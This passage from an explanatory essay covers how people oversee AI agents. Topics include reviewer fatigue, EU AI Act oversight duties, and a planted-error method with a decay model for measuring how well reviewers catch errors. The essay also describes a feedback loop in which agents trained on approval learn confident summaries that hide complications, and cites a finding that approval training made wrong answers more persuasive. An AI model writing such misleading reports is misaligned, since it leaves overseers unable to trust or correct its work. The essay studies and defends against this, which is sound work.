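Another proposal is to monitor the reviewers. If someone spends less and less time on each review but approves as much as ever, they may have stopped reading. Alternatively, they may have become faster, or the agent may have improved. Planted errors could help distinguish these explanations. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that a company could use the data to judge employees' performance. Reviewers who know their employer tracks their time can also leave the page open for longer.

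Weak review could also make later review weaker. If a developer trains an agent on people's approvals, and tired reviewers approve whatever sounds confident, the agent will learn to write confident summaries that hide complications. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a possible feedback loop. Wen and colleagues found that training on human approval made wrong answers more persuasive, which shows that at least part of the loop can happen.

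One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for people to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that people have to authorise while it is still working. This difference matters less when someone can review finished work at their own pace. The reply also relies on developers' reports that their attention has declined and on brain measurements from people using AI, which are weak evidence about how well people review.

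They argue that better explanations and logs would not be enough, because people rarely study the details and explanations can be wrong. They still want better tools, but no interface can help a reviewer who is exhausted or doesn't know the subject.

Most of the proposals from Mitchell and colleagues address deference, fatigue or fading skill. Breaks and better approval screens help people use the knowledge they have, but they won't teach a newcomer that attackers can choose a return address. Mitchell and colleagues also say companies should assign oversight to people with the expertise to evaluate the output, which assumes that such people are available.

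### What EU law asks for

The EU's AI Act requires competent human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include some systems used in hiring and in assessing creditworthiness. As Gan and Gan summarise it, Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively and remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

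The Act doesn't specify how overseers should stay competent when AI does the routine work, or how anyone should verify that they could manage if part of the system failed. A bank might appoint an experienced loan officer to oversee an AI system that assesses applications. She may then go five years without assessing one herself. Someone could argue that she no longer has the "necessary competence", but the Act sets no minimum amount of practice or regular test that would settle the matter.

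The reactor rules are easier to enforce because an inspector can count shifts and read test results. But they cover one job in one industry, and no single number of hours would suit every high-risk use of AI under the Act. A more workable rule might require each organisation to choose a detection target, test its overseers regularly and keep the results. Much of what agents do, such as writing ordinary business software, would still not count as high-risk.

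Stricter rules would also be expensive. *Regulating AI Agents (2026)* points out that human oversight can cost a lot and undercut the main reason for using agents, their ability to work on their own.

### Measuring verification capacity

Any of these methods could fail without anyone noticing, as the FAA's advice might have. Gan and Gan propose a way for an organisation to test how well its reviewers catch errors. The organisation first chooses a kind of error, such as missing security checks in login code, and decides what share of those errors reviewers must catch and how many false alarms it can accept.

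It then collects changes that the reviewers haven't seen and has independent experts establish which are faulty. If real errors are too rare, it can plant some in changes that the experts have verified. Reviewers judge some cases with their usual AI checker and comparable ones without it. The unaided cases should resemble what people would face if the checker failed. For example, if the checker is most likely to fail on unfamiliar software, these cases should include some.

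The organisation should also test the checker on its own, using new cases from current work. A checker can get worse without any visible failure, for example because the organisation has adopted a programming language that the checker handles badly. Reviewers who trust it would then miss more faults.

The main drawback of such a test is the time it takes reviewers. If each case takes 15 minutes, a test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases takes 50 hours, almost as long as the reactor operators' quarterly minimum. Using 400 sound cases instead of 100 reduces the standard error of the sensitivity index in Gan and Gan's example from about 0.25 to 0.16, but lengthens the test to 125 hours. Reviewers who learn the answers afterwards also get some practice from the test.

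Repeating the test shows how quickly skill fades and how much training restores. Gan and Gan describe the change from one period to the next as

$$y_{t+1} = q\,y_t + u_t$$

Here *y* is the reviewers' unaided d' squared, minus the same measure for people without special training. *q* is the share of *y* that remains after each period, and *u* is the amount that practice and training add. Suppose a group's *y* starts at 2.46 and falls to 2.09 after one period with no unaided checking. Then *q* is 0.85. If a similar group that practises on planted errors stays at 2.46, the exercises add 0.37 per period, which replaces what the first group lost. The organisation can use *q* to calculate how much skill to hold in reserve.

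One reviewer's test results are too noisy to show reliably whether their skill has declined. In Gan and Gan's example, a single test with 200 cases measures d' squared with a standard error of about 0.8, more than twice the loss of 0.37 that it would need to detect. An organisation would have to test about 73 reviewers twice to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that loss. After five periods without practice, the loss would be about 1.37, and testing about six reviewers would be enough. Small companies would therefore have to pool their results with others or wait longer between tests, and if they waited, the loss might already be large by the time they detected it.

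To find out whether AI tools cause the loss of skill, Gan and Gan propose giving teams a checking tool in random order and regularly testing every team without it. They would also give extra training to some teams, chosen at random. If unaided scores fell after teams got the tool, but not in teams with the extra training, that would be good evidence that training can replace the lost practice. Testing new hires too would show how long beginners take to reach the required level, and whether those who start as reviewers ever reach it.
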